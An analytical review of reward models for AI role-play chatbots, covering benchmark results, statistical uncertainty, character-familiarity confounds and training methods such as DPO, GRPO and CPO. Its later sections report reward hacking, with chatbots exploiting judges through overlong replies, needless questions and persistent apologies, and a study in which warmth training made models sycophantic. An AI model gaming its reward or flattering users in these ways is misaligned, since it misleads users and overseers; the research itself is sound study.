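Ding and colleagues calculate pairwise accuracy for each of the seven tasks and average the seven figures, so each task counts equally.

The published percentages show how many pairs each task has. For attractiveness, almost every figure is a multiple of 1/68, such as CharacterRM's 55.88% (38 out of 68) and RoleRM's 88.24% (60 out of 68). The same reasoning gives 54 pairs for narrative, 66 for scene transition, 71 for role consistency, 50 for instruction following, 59 for safety and 63 for coherence over many turns. The total is 431 pairs.

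Ding and colleagues tested general language models as prompted judges in two ways. In one, the model chose the better reply, then chose again with the order reversed, and inconsistent answers counted as a tie. In the other, it scored each reply from 0 to 9. They report whichever method worked better for each model, which gives prompted judges a slight advantage. Some of the prompted judges' results include half points, which suggests that a tie earned half a point. For example, GPT-5's 62.5% for attractiveness is 42.5 out of 68.

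### RoleRMBench's results

The table shows the most important judges. Some published overall figures differ from the average of the seven tasks by up to 0.9 points.

| Judge | Overall | Narrative | Scene transition | Role consistency | Instructions | Safety | Coherence | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 80.3% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 82.5% | 88.2% |
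| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 76.0% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM | 70.4% | 66.7% | 65.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 64.8% | 75.8% | 67.6% | 66.0% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 66.2% | 82.0% | 60.2% | 66.7% | 62.5% |
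| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2% | 68.5% | 62.9% | 65.5% | 75.0% | 61.0% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| CharacterRM | 61.1% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 56.3% | 72.0% | 52.5% | 65.1% | 55.9% |

InternLM2-20B-Reward, Tulu and Skywork, which are general reward models trained mainly on assistants' answers, all beat CharacterRM by about 9 points. The newest general language models in the test date from August 2025, so current ones may do better. On the six tasks other than narrative, GPT-5-mini averaged 70.1% and the larger GPT-5 averaged 67.2%.

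The other 13 reward models scored as follows.

| Reward model | Overall | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.7% | 66.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO-RM | 67.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM | 66.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 65.1% | 61.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama-3.1-70B | 58.5% | 57.4% |
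| GRM-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| QRM-Llama-3.1-8B-v2 | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| OffsetBias-Llama-3-8B | 47.2% | 45.6% |

Model size doesn't explain much of the difference in scores. INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters and scores below several models with 7 or 8 billion. Training data seems to matter more. Skywork's first model built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 53.5%, and its second-generation model built on the same base scores 64.2%.

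Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 also helps explain RoleRM's score. Judging by its name, it was trained on the same 80,000 general pairs that Ding and colleagues added to RoleRM's data, and RoleRM also started from Llama-3.1-8B. The Skywork model scores only 52.0%, so those pairs alone can't account for RoleRM's 88.3%. Most of the advantage must come from the role-play data or from combining the two.

Role consistency is RoleRM's weakest task. It is also slightly harder than narrative for the other 17 reward models, which average 56.8% on role consistency and 59.6% on narrative, although Ding and colleagues single out narrative as the task where general reward models do worst. Knowledge of a particular person should help most when deciding whether a line suits them, so a test with new characters would be most revealing on role consistency.

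### What 68 pairs can show

With only 68 pairs for attractiveness, the margins of error are wide. CharacterRM's 55.9% has a 95% interval from about 44% to 67%, so it may be a moderately useful judge of attractiveness or no better than guessing. RoleRM's 88.2% has an interval from about 79% to 94%, well above CharacterRM's.

RoleRM's lead over Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best general reward model on this task, is less secure. RoleRM got 60 pairs right and Skywork got 53. If RoleRM corrected seven of Skywork's mistakes and made no new ones, chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result. If the two disagreed on 21 pairs and RoleRM was right on 14, chance would produce a lead that large about one time in five. Publishing each judge's answer to each pair would show how easily chance could explain the lead.

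Overall scores are more precise because they use all 431 pairs. Their margin of error is 4 to 5 points for most judges and about 3 for RoleRM. RoleRM's lead is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the order of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could easily change with a different set of pairs.

Ding and colleagues describe the lead over the best general reward model as more than 24%. This is a relative figure, since an accuracy of 88.3% is about 25% higher than one of 70.6%. The difference is about 18 percentage points. The share of wrong answers falls from 29.4% to 11.7%, a reduction of 60%.

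### Why RoleRM's score is not a test on new characters

RoleRM's training data comes partly from CoSER, RoleMRC, CharacterBench and CharacterEval, the same four collections used to build the test. Ding and colleagues keep the training and test examples separate, but the same characters can appear in both. Every character in CharacterEval's test portion also appears in its training portion. RoleRM may have been trained on dozens of replies from a character such as Lv Xiucai before judging his replies in the test.

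Even the dialogues in RoleRM's training data and RoleRMBench could overlap by accident. CharacterBench took its literary dialogues from CharacterEval's test portion, so the same dialogue could enter the training data through CharacterBench and RoleRMBench through CharacterEval. Comparing the dialogues' text would catch this, but relying on each collection's own split would not.

Researchers could use the existing labels to find out how much familiar characters helped. They would list the characters in RoleRM's training data, divide the 431 test pairs by whether their character appears there, and report accuracy for each group. If 150 pairs had unseen characters, an accuracy near 88% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop.

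CharacterRM's 61.1% is not a clean test on new characters either. It trained on CharacterEval's characters, some of whom appear in RoleRMBench, while the rest are new to it. Several other things changed at the same time:

- Source works: new books and scripts bring new settings and new styles of writing.
- Language: CharacterRM trained on Chinese dialogues, but much of RoleRMBench is in English.
- Reply-writing models: CharacterRM learned from the replies of older chatbots, while DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote or paraphrased many of those in RoleRMBench.
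- Scoring format: somebody has to decide which of CharacterRM's metrics, or which average of them, stands for overall quality.

Any of these could have lowered CharacterRM's score. For RoleRM, most of them were the same in training and testing, which probably raised its score. Comparing RoleRM's 88.3% with ChARM's 62.6% is even less informative, because RoleRMBench contains unusually clear pairs.

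A judge can also score well on new characters by recognising which model wrote each reply. In RoleplayPref, six models reply to each dialogue, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B. If people preferred Claude's reply to Qwen's in 70% of cases, a judge that only recognised Claude's style could be right on 70% of those pairs, whatever the character, so holding out characters would not expose the shortcut.

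### Evidence from chatbots

Most recent experiments on generalisation in role-play test the chatbots that produce replies rather than the judges that score them, but they are still useful, mainly for their methods.

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, separate three kinds of change. They trained 11 language models on short dialogues between English-language users and real people as characters. They then tested the models in three new conditions:

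- Users with German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds.
- Fictional characters from literature, film, theatre and games.
- Recombined dialogues, such as eight turns instead of four.

Replies got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, and changes in the user carried the highest risk. A judge may have the same weakness, and a test with new characters but the same simulated users would not reveal it.

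Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much a chatbot can deteriorate, using their own measure of reply quality:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\hat H \sum_{z \in \{u, a, d\}} \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_z \,\|\, Q_z)} + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

The sum covers the user ($u$), the character ($a$) and the dialogue ($d$). For each one, the Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how far the test distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$, and is zero when they match. $\hat H$ reflects how unpredictable the replies are, and $\Delta$ how much the chatbot's replies differ from the reference replies. Because of the square root, cutting the divergence for characters to a quarter only halves their contribution. The formula gives only an upper limit on the damage, and nobody has yet derived a version for judges.

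Prompted judges scored the replies in these experiments. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of three models to reduce individual biases. But if all three judged Korean dialogues less accurately than English ones, some of the chatbots' apparent decline would be due to the judges' errors. Studies of how chatbots generalise therefore also need judges that have passed a similar test.

*Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) goes further by changing the whole benchmark. A chatbot trained on CharacterEval was tested on RAIDEN without further training and had the best average score among the methods compared. This is encouraging for the training method, but the characters, questions and criteria all changed together, so the result can't show how much difference the new characters made. The result also isn't evidence about CharacterRM, because GPT-4o did the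 scoring.

### Hiding the names

A model that recognizes a famous character's name can draw on much more information than the profile contains. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name in CharacterEval's profiles and dialogues with a placeholder before three chatbots wrote their replies. CharacterRM's average score for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79 for GPT-4o and from 3.25 to 3.23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and rose very slightly for Llama-3.1-405B. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. The test may understate the effect because other characters' names stayed in place, and a model can easily guess that an unnamed boy whose friends are Ron and Hermione is Harry Potter.

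Peng and Chen put the names back before scoring, so that hiding them affected only the chatbots. This was sensible for their purpose, but CharacterRM had been trained on the same 77 characters. A chatbot given the name Lv Xiucai may quote Confucius more often, and CharacterRM may have learned to reward that. Part of GPT-4o's drop could come from CharacterRM giving lower scores to replies that lack such familiar details.

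Testing the judge requires the opposite arrangement, in which the replies stay the same and only the names change. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) is a good example of this method, although it tests how well language models understand dialogue. The researchers renamed every character in 508 multiple-choice questions from 170 scenes, while keeping ranks, relationships and meanings the same. They did this twice with different sets of names, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unlucky choice. On average, accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points for four of the five models, and the fifth kept its overall accuracy.

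To test a reward model, researchers could rename the characters in a few hundred pairs of replies and count how often the judge's preference changes. They could also change where a catchphrase appears. If the judge prefers the worse of Lv's two replies once "Confucius once said" is added to it, it has learned the phrase rather than how he uses it. For well-known characters, new raters should also rate some of the renamed pairs, because people may judge differently when they don't recognise the character.

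### A better test

The cleanest way to measure familiarity is to swap the groups. Researchers divide the characters at random into groups 1 and 2, train one judge on each group with the same number of pairs, and test both judges on both groups, using pairs that neither has trained on. Every test pair then involves a character that one judge knows and the other doesn't. With $a_{jk}$ for the accuracy of judge $j$ on group $k$, the benefit of familiarity is

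$$\frac{(a_{11} - a_{21}) + (a_{22} - a_{12})}{2}$$

Suppose judge 1 gets 74% on its own characters and 62% on the others, while judge 2 gets 70% on its own and 66% on the others. Accuracy on new characters is 12 points lower for judge 1 and 4 points lower for judge 2. The formula gives a drop of 8 points. The two judges' drops differ from 8 because group 2's pairs are 4 points harder for both judges.

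The same method works for other kinds of change. Researchers should hold out one thing at a time and keep the others as similar as possible.

| Held out | Kept the same | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Works, languages, reply-writing models | The judge relies on what it learned about individuals |
| Whole works, with all their characters | Languages, reply-writing models | It relies on shared settings or an author's style |
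| A language | Characters, reply-writing models | Its standards depend on the wording of one language |
| Reply-writing models | Characters, works, languages | It recognises particular models' habits |

Holding out a character is a different test from holding out a whole work. If Tong Xiangyu is in the training data and Lv Xiucai is not, the judge has still learned about the inn where they both work. For the language test, people should label the replies in each language separately instead of reusing the labels from the original replies after translating them. Every judge should use the same kind of score and the same rule for ties throughout.

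Uncertainty should reflect the number of characters as well as the number of pairs. A simple method is to resample by character:

1. Draw characters at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include all of a character's pairs each time that character comes up.
3. Calculate the accuracy.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

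If a few characters account for most of a judge's mistakes, this range will be much wider than the usual formula gives. In an ordinary comparison between seen and unseen characters, reliably detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,400 independent pairs in each group, and more if each character has many pairs. Swapping the groups reduces this number because both judges score the same pairs.

Researchers should also plot accuracy on unseen characters against the number of characters in the training data. Fang and colleagues show how accuracy changes with the number of training pairs, but adding pairs may also add characters. To separate the two effects, a team could build training sets of 4,800 pairs each, covering 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters, with pairs per character falling from 96 to 6. RoleplayPref has enough characters for this, though most of its pairs would need human labels.

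CharacterBench combines data with very different numbers of dialogues per character. In one part, human role-players created 3,269 dialogues with 2,485 characters, about 1.3 each. The part from CharacterEval has 4,563 dialogues with 77 characters, about 59 each, so a judge trained on it has far more opportunity to learn about individual characters. If accuracy on new characters is still rising at 800 training characters, a team that can afford more labels should spend the money on more characters. If accuracy levels off at 100, more labels for the characters the team already has, or more raters for each pair, would probably help more.

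## Using the scores to train role-playing chatbots

Ranking chatbots with a reward model doesn't change them, but training a chatbot on the model's scores can teach it the model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model overrates apologies, the chatbot will probably play characters who apologise too often.

### Two ways to train on scores

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a chatbot on pairs of replies. The developer collects several replies to each context, scores them, and pairs a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one. With $x$ for the context, $y_w$ for the better reply, $y_l$ for the worse one, $\pi_\theta$ for the chatbot and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of it from before training, the loss is

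$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the change in a reply's probability in place of its score. Suppose reply A, in which Mara sets out a second cup, is better than reply B, the helpline answer. At the start the chatbot and the copy are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes A about 7 times as likely as before and B about a twentieth as likely, the bracket comes to 5, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

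The formula depends only on the gap between the two changes, so the loss would also be 0.47 if A became less likely and B's likelihood fell much further. The chatbot would then be moving towards replies that nobody had judged. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the formula treats narrow and clear wins alike unless the developer filters out the narrow ones.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new replies as it trains, and the judge scores them. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to the same context and compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

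$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A reply's advantage is its score minus the average score of the replies being compared, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. If the judge scores replies A, B and C at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, their advantages are about 1.39, -0.93 and -0.46. Training makes the words in replies with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the others less likely. To limit these changes, training caps how much a single step can alter a word's probability and penalizes moving away from the original model.

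DPO usually trains on a fixed set of replies, often written by other chatbots, so the chatbot can learn to exploit only the reward model's scoring errors in that set. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot can find new errors as it generates its own replies, and it learns to keep exploiting them because those replies are rewarded every time.

### ChARM's results

Fang and colleagues used DPO, with ChARM scoring the six models' replies to each dialogue in RoleplayPref. They sampled 3,432 dialogues each in Chinese and English and trained a separate chatbot for each language, at two sizes. They repeated the training with scores from a plain Bradley-Terry reward model. The table shows the results on CharacterEval, which is in Chinese.

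| Chatbot | Attractiveness | Conversational ability | Character consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.14 | 3.69 | 2.92 | 3.25 |
| With Bradley-Terry scores | 3.22 | 3.57 | 2.98 | 3.26 |
| With ChARM's scores | 3.61 | 3.79 | 3.35 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 3.20 | 3.68 | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| With Bradley-Terry scores | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.51 |
| With ChARM's scores | 3.77 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

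Training with ChARM's scores improved every group of qualities in both the smaller and the larger chatbot. Training with Bradley-Terry scores made the smaller chatbot slightly more attractive but lowered its conversational ability from 3.69 to 3.57. Fang and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect" and attribute it to weak reward signals. But the same kind of scores improved the larger chatbot's conversational ability, so weak signals don't always have this effect.

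The Bradley-Terry scores surprisingly helped the larger chatbot, even though that reward model was barely better than guessing on unfamiliar characters. This may be because random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs, while even a slight consistent preference adds up. A reward model that is right 55% of the time can therefore improve a chatbot, but it can also pass on a small bias towards bracketed actions.

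The gains are much smaller on RoleplayEval. With ChARM's scores, the 7B chatbot's average rose from 3.87 to 3.91 in Chinese and from 3.83 to 3.91 in English. Empathy was unchanged in Chinese and fell in English. Knowledge and consistency fell in Chinese, by 0.05 and 0.06. With Bradley-Terry scores, the overall average fell to 3.76 in Chinese and 3.73 in English. English empathy fell by the same amount as with ChARM's scores, so the drop isn't specific to ChARM's margin. The 32B chatbot did better, rising from 3.95 to 4.07 in Chinese and from 3.90 to 4.10 in English, with small losses in empathy.

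GPT-4o scores RoleplayEval, and the reward model CharacterRM scores CharacterEval. Like ChARM, CharacterRM was trained on Chinese annotators' judgements of role-play, and the gains are largest on CharacterEval. The two reward models may have learned the same real preferences, which GPT-4o's scores don't reflect, or they may share a shortcut, such as scoring replies higher for bracketed actions. Self-evolution, which added losing replies with the actions deleted, can't be the main source of such a shortcut, because the chatbots scored almost as well without it (3.59 for attractiveness at 7B, compared with 3.61).

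The trained chatbots may also have learned the style of the models that wrote the preferred replies. A Doubao role-playing model wrote a sixth of the replies, and the 7B chatbot averages 3.58 on CharacterEval, almost the same as Doubao-Pro-Character's 3.59. Training a chatbot to prefer Doubao's reply in every pair, without a reward model, would show how much of the gain comes from imitation.

Fang and colleagues' five raters preferred the 32B chatbot to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Doubao-Pro-Character. They didn't compare it with Qwen2.5-32B before training, so the result doesn't show how much of the chatbot's appeal came from ChARM.

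### When the score rises and the quality falls

When a chatbot is trained to maximise the score from an imperfect reward model, its actual quality tends to improve at first, then level off and decline, even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people use it as a target.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard study of optimising against reward models. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the scores from both. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), quality eventually fell whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the highest-scoring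 of several replies.

For picking the best of $n$ replies, they found that real quality roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the selected replies have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = 2$ and is back where it started at $d = 4$. Since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the best of $n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies, and the best of 16 stays well short of it at about 1.35. Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake and can keep moving for as long as training lasts.

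Newer work finds the same pattern in subjective tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for counselling and creative writing against reward models, and tracked quality on a separate benchmark for each task. The reward kept climbing while the benchmark scores began to fall. The researchers then added penalties that change during training, a method called Dynalize. Quality improved for much longer and ended above the peak reached with the reward model alone, even though the reward was usually lower. The decline was measured by benchmarks rather than a panel of people, but a rising reward with falling benchmark scores is the pattern expected from over-optimisation.

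The faults that chatbots learn are often easy to recognise. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to write dialogue and used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the judge. The trained models wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details for no reason, asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and used brackets to offer several alternative lines. The researchers added filters and a reward for length, but new tricks replaced the old ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

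*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chatbot being trained on those scores learned to apologise persistently, until the training run collapsed. A similar flaw would be hard to notice in an empathy score, because phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that" sound empathetic. The score would rise even as the character began to sound like a helpline.

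Retraining the reward model on new human judgements of the chatbot's latest replies slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Role-play researchers have mostly tried to change the reward instead.

### Comparing replies within a group

A chatbot's replies to the same context are usually similar, so a judge that scores each one separately may give them nearly the same score. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO then magnifies the noise in these scores. If three replies score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, their advantages are about -0.7, 1.4 and -0.7. If they score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the advantages are about 1.2, 0 and -1.2. The chatbot learns at least as much from a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, as from a difference of 0.1 or 0.2.

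Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO) shows the judge all the replies to a context at once. The judge analyses them against written criteria and ranks them before scoring them. The rest of the training is like GRPO. In the experiments, the chatbot wrote 16 replies to each context and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acted as a prompted judge, so CPO didn't use a reward model trained on human ratings. A separate penalty discourages long replies, and a reply over the maximum length ends up with a reward of 0.

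Seeing the replies together made prompted judges agree better with people. Ye and colleagues collected five replies to each of 50 contexts and had both people and models score them:

| Judge | Correlation when scoring replies separately | Correlation when scoring them together |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The effect on the trained chatbots was smaller. After ordinary training on role-play dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3.29 on CharacterEval. GRPO raised this to 3.30 and CPO to 3.36. With CPO, attractiveness rose from 3.20 to 3.30 and empathy from 3.12 to 3.23, but human-likeness fell from 3.57 to 3.49. CPO left the averages of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B unchanged at 3.38 and 3.20, while GRPO slightly lowered both.

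Ye and colleagues also used the group scores for DPO, pairing the best reply in each group with the worst. These are the CharacterEval results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training method | Conversational ability | Character consistency | Attractiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.71 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| DPO, replies scored separately | 3.34 | 3.19 | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| DPO, replies scored together | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
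| CPO | 3.75 | 3.03 | 3.30 | 3.36 |

With separate scores, DPO produced the same trade-off that Fang and colleagues describe, improving character but making conversation much worse. Scoring the replies together removed nearly all of that loss. DPO also gave a higher average than CPO's reinforcement learning, including on Llama-3-8B, where the averages were 3.49 and 3.20. The better scores seem to matter more than the more elaborate training method.

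In a third test, CharacterArena, two chatbots hold whole conversations with the same simulated user and DeepSeek-R1 picks the better one. The 7B chatbot trained with CPO beat its starting version 75% of the time and the GRPO version 58% of the time. But the test uses the training characters, so it doesn't show how CPO would do with Mara.

Human judges favored CPO less strongly. Three graduate students compared 15-turn conversations in 50 scenarios. They preferred CPO to the starting version in 58% of cases and the starting version in 36%. Against GRPO, they preferred CPO in 54% and GRPO in 39%. The GRPO comparison works out at 25 wins and 18 losses for CPO, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. For the 29 wins and 18 losses against the starting version, the probability is about one in seven. The students agreed moderately, with a Fleiss'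 kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

CharacterArena's judge, DeepSeek-R1, was less reliable when human raters disagreed. On 200 pairs of conversations, each labelled by five people, it matched the human verdict 73.9% of the time when all five agreed, but 43.5% when only three did.

### Rewards that a program can check

Another response is to reward things that a program can verify, which leaves no judge to fool. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, a different team from the one that developed RC.Score, require the chatbot to reason before it replies. In its reasoning it has to name which of ten elements matters most at that moment, such as the character's knowledge, style, worldview or emotion, and describe what the profile implies about it. The program then gives three rewards:

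- one for choosing the same element as a reference answer
- one for describing it in similar words to the reference, measured by overlap in single words
- one for a reply that shares words with a reference reply

For Mara's storm, the reference might choose "emotion" and describe a woman who hides her kindness behind a brusque manner. A chatbot that chose "knowledge" and described the lamp's machinery would get none of the first reward and little of the second.

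Some characters earn high rewards more easily than others, which could let them dominate training. The program therefore sorts characters into seven groups by their profiles and compares each reward with what is usual for that character's group.

The reward for overlap uses BLEU, even though BLEU gives no credit to a good reply in different words. Tang and colleagues intend it as a loose guide. It moves the chatbot towards the right style early in training. The reward later levelled off at a low value, which suggests that the chatbot didn't simply learn to copy.

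Only 650 training examples were enough to raise Qwen2.5-7B's average on CharacterBench from 3.73 to 3.83. Ordinary training on dialogues lowered it to 3.59. The gains are mostly in qualities with something to check:

| Quality | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Llama-3.2-3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.59 | 4.28 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.36 | 2.69 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Handling the character's own emotions | 3.24 | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.46 |
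| Responding to the user's emotions | 3.10 | 3.07 | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Human-likeness | 3.12 | 3.03 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Engagement | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 2.97 |

Engagement, the closest of these to attractiveness, didn't improve on the larger model and fell clearly on the smaller one. Tang and colleagues also retrained the Qwen chatbot, removing one part of the method at a time. Each of these versions scored higher than the full method on responding to the user's emotions. The version trained without the reward for resembling a reference reply scored highest (3.19), but its memory and factual accuracy were worse. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a reference reply is a better guide to what a character knows than to how the character might comfort somebody.

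The Qwen chatbot also improved from 0.727 to 0.769 on SocialBench, a mainly multiple-choice test that it hadn't trained on. Four graduate students held four-turn conversations with 20 characters on five chatbots and compared the conversations anonymously. Character-R1 was among the best. A chatbot won a comparison only if it was better on both knowledge and style. The students weren't asked which character they would rather talk to.

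### Giving more weight to words that fit the profile

A judge gives one score to the whole reply, which usually mixes distinctive lines with stock ones. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* reports that chatbots in training kept producing gestures, thoughts and lines that would fit almost any character, even as their rewards rose. If "(smiles softly)" appears in a reply that scores well for other reasons, GRPO reinforces it along with the rest of the reply.

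The paper's method, Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), changes how much each word counts. After the chatbot has written a reply, the program runs the text through the model twice, with and without the character profile, and measures the model's uncertainty about each next token as entropy, $H$. The difference is

$$s_t = H(\text{without profile}) - H(\text{with profile})$$

A value far from 0 in either direction means that the profile affected the model at that point. If $|s_t|$ is at least 0.1, the token counts up to 1.2 times as much in a reply with a positive advantage, and 0.9 times as much in a reply with a negative one. Other tokens count normally. Training therefore reinforces distinctive choices more in better replies and discourages them less in worse ones, so the chatbot is less likely to stop making them.

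Suppose the model's entropy before the word "cup" in reply A is 2.1 without Mara's profile and 1.5 with it. The difference is 0.6, so the word gets the full weight of 1.2 if the reply does well. But entropy measures only how uncertain the model is, not which words are most likely, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. If the profile changed the most likely first word from "Welcome" to "Sit" and the model gave its top word a 90% probability both times, $s_t$ could be 0 at the point where Mara's character shows most.

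When a reply scores highly, RAPO gives more weight in training to the words that depend on the character. The scores come from Qwen3-30B, which is prompted to grade the chatbot's reasoning and reply against detailed criteria, so RAPO doesn't correct them if Qwen3-30B judges role-play poorly.

On CoSER, where GPT-4o-mini scores conversations between book characters, RAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 41.3 to 47.7, compared with 45.8 for GRPO and 41.9 for CPO. Unlike the untrained chatbot, all three trained ones also reasoned in a structured way before replying. CPO's poor result comes from a rival team's version of the method with a different judge, so it is weak evidence about the original.

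RAPO's improvement on CoSER came mainly from the storyline and from how human the characters seemed. The score for fidelity to the character was 37.4 before training, 34.5 with GRPO and 37.5 with RAPO, so RAPO only prevented a loss. It did raise fidelity on Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 39.3, but on Llama-3.1-8B it raised fidelity less than GRPO did.

RAPO also led GRPO on CharacterEval, with an average of 3.33 to 3.29. The paper highlights persona behaviour, where RAPO scores 3.81 and GRPO 2.74, but some of GRPO's figures may be in the wrong columns. GRPO scores 3.70 for persona utterance, while no other chatbot in the table exceeds 3.35, and two closely related methods score 3.64 and 3.70 for behaviour. If the figures are misplaced, RAPO's true lead on behaviour would be much smaller, but the averages would not change.

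Five PhD candidates compared conversations from 20 CoSER scenes for each of three starting models. RAPO won 70% of comparisons with the untrained chatbots and 55% to 60% of those with other reinforcement learning methods. With so few scenes, only the lead over the untrained chatbots is convincing.

### What happens to empathy

None of these methods was designed to make characters kinder, and their effect on empathy is small and inconsistent. The benchmarks use different scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

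| Method and starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChARM with DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | RoleplayEval, Chinese | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| ChARM with DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | RoleplayEval, English | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| CPO, Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterEval | 3.12 | 3.23 |
| CPO, Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterEval | 3.24 | 3.20 |
| Character-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterBench, English | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Character-R1, Llama-3.2-3B | CharacterBench, English | 3.05 | 3.13 |
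| RAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterEval | 3.16 | 3.35 |

A developer who wants a comforting companion could reward empathy more. Even if raters liked the result, it might not be good for users.

### Warmth and wrong answers

In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write warmer replies, then gave them tasks on which a mistake could do harm. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They more often endorsed conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave bad medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem.

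Telling people what they want to hear in this way is usually called sycophancy. The researchers also trained models to sound cold and found no comparable decline, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the problem. But the models learned from examples of warm writing, not from a reward model, and they were answering as assistants. The study is therefore a reason for caution about empathy rewards for fictional characters, though it didn't measure their effect.

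Reply A shows how reassurance can be confused with accuracy. Mara tells the traveller that the first boat goes at six and that "no bride was ever on time". Raters would probably enjoy the line and give it credit for reassurance. If the crossing takes four hours and the wedding is at nine, the reassurance is false, but the rating schemes for attractiveness and empathy include no penalty for that. This hardly matters in a story, but it matters a great deal when a lonely user asks a companion character trained with the same reward whether to stop taking a medicine.

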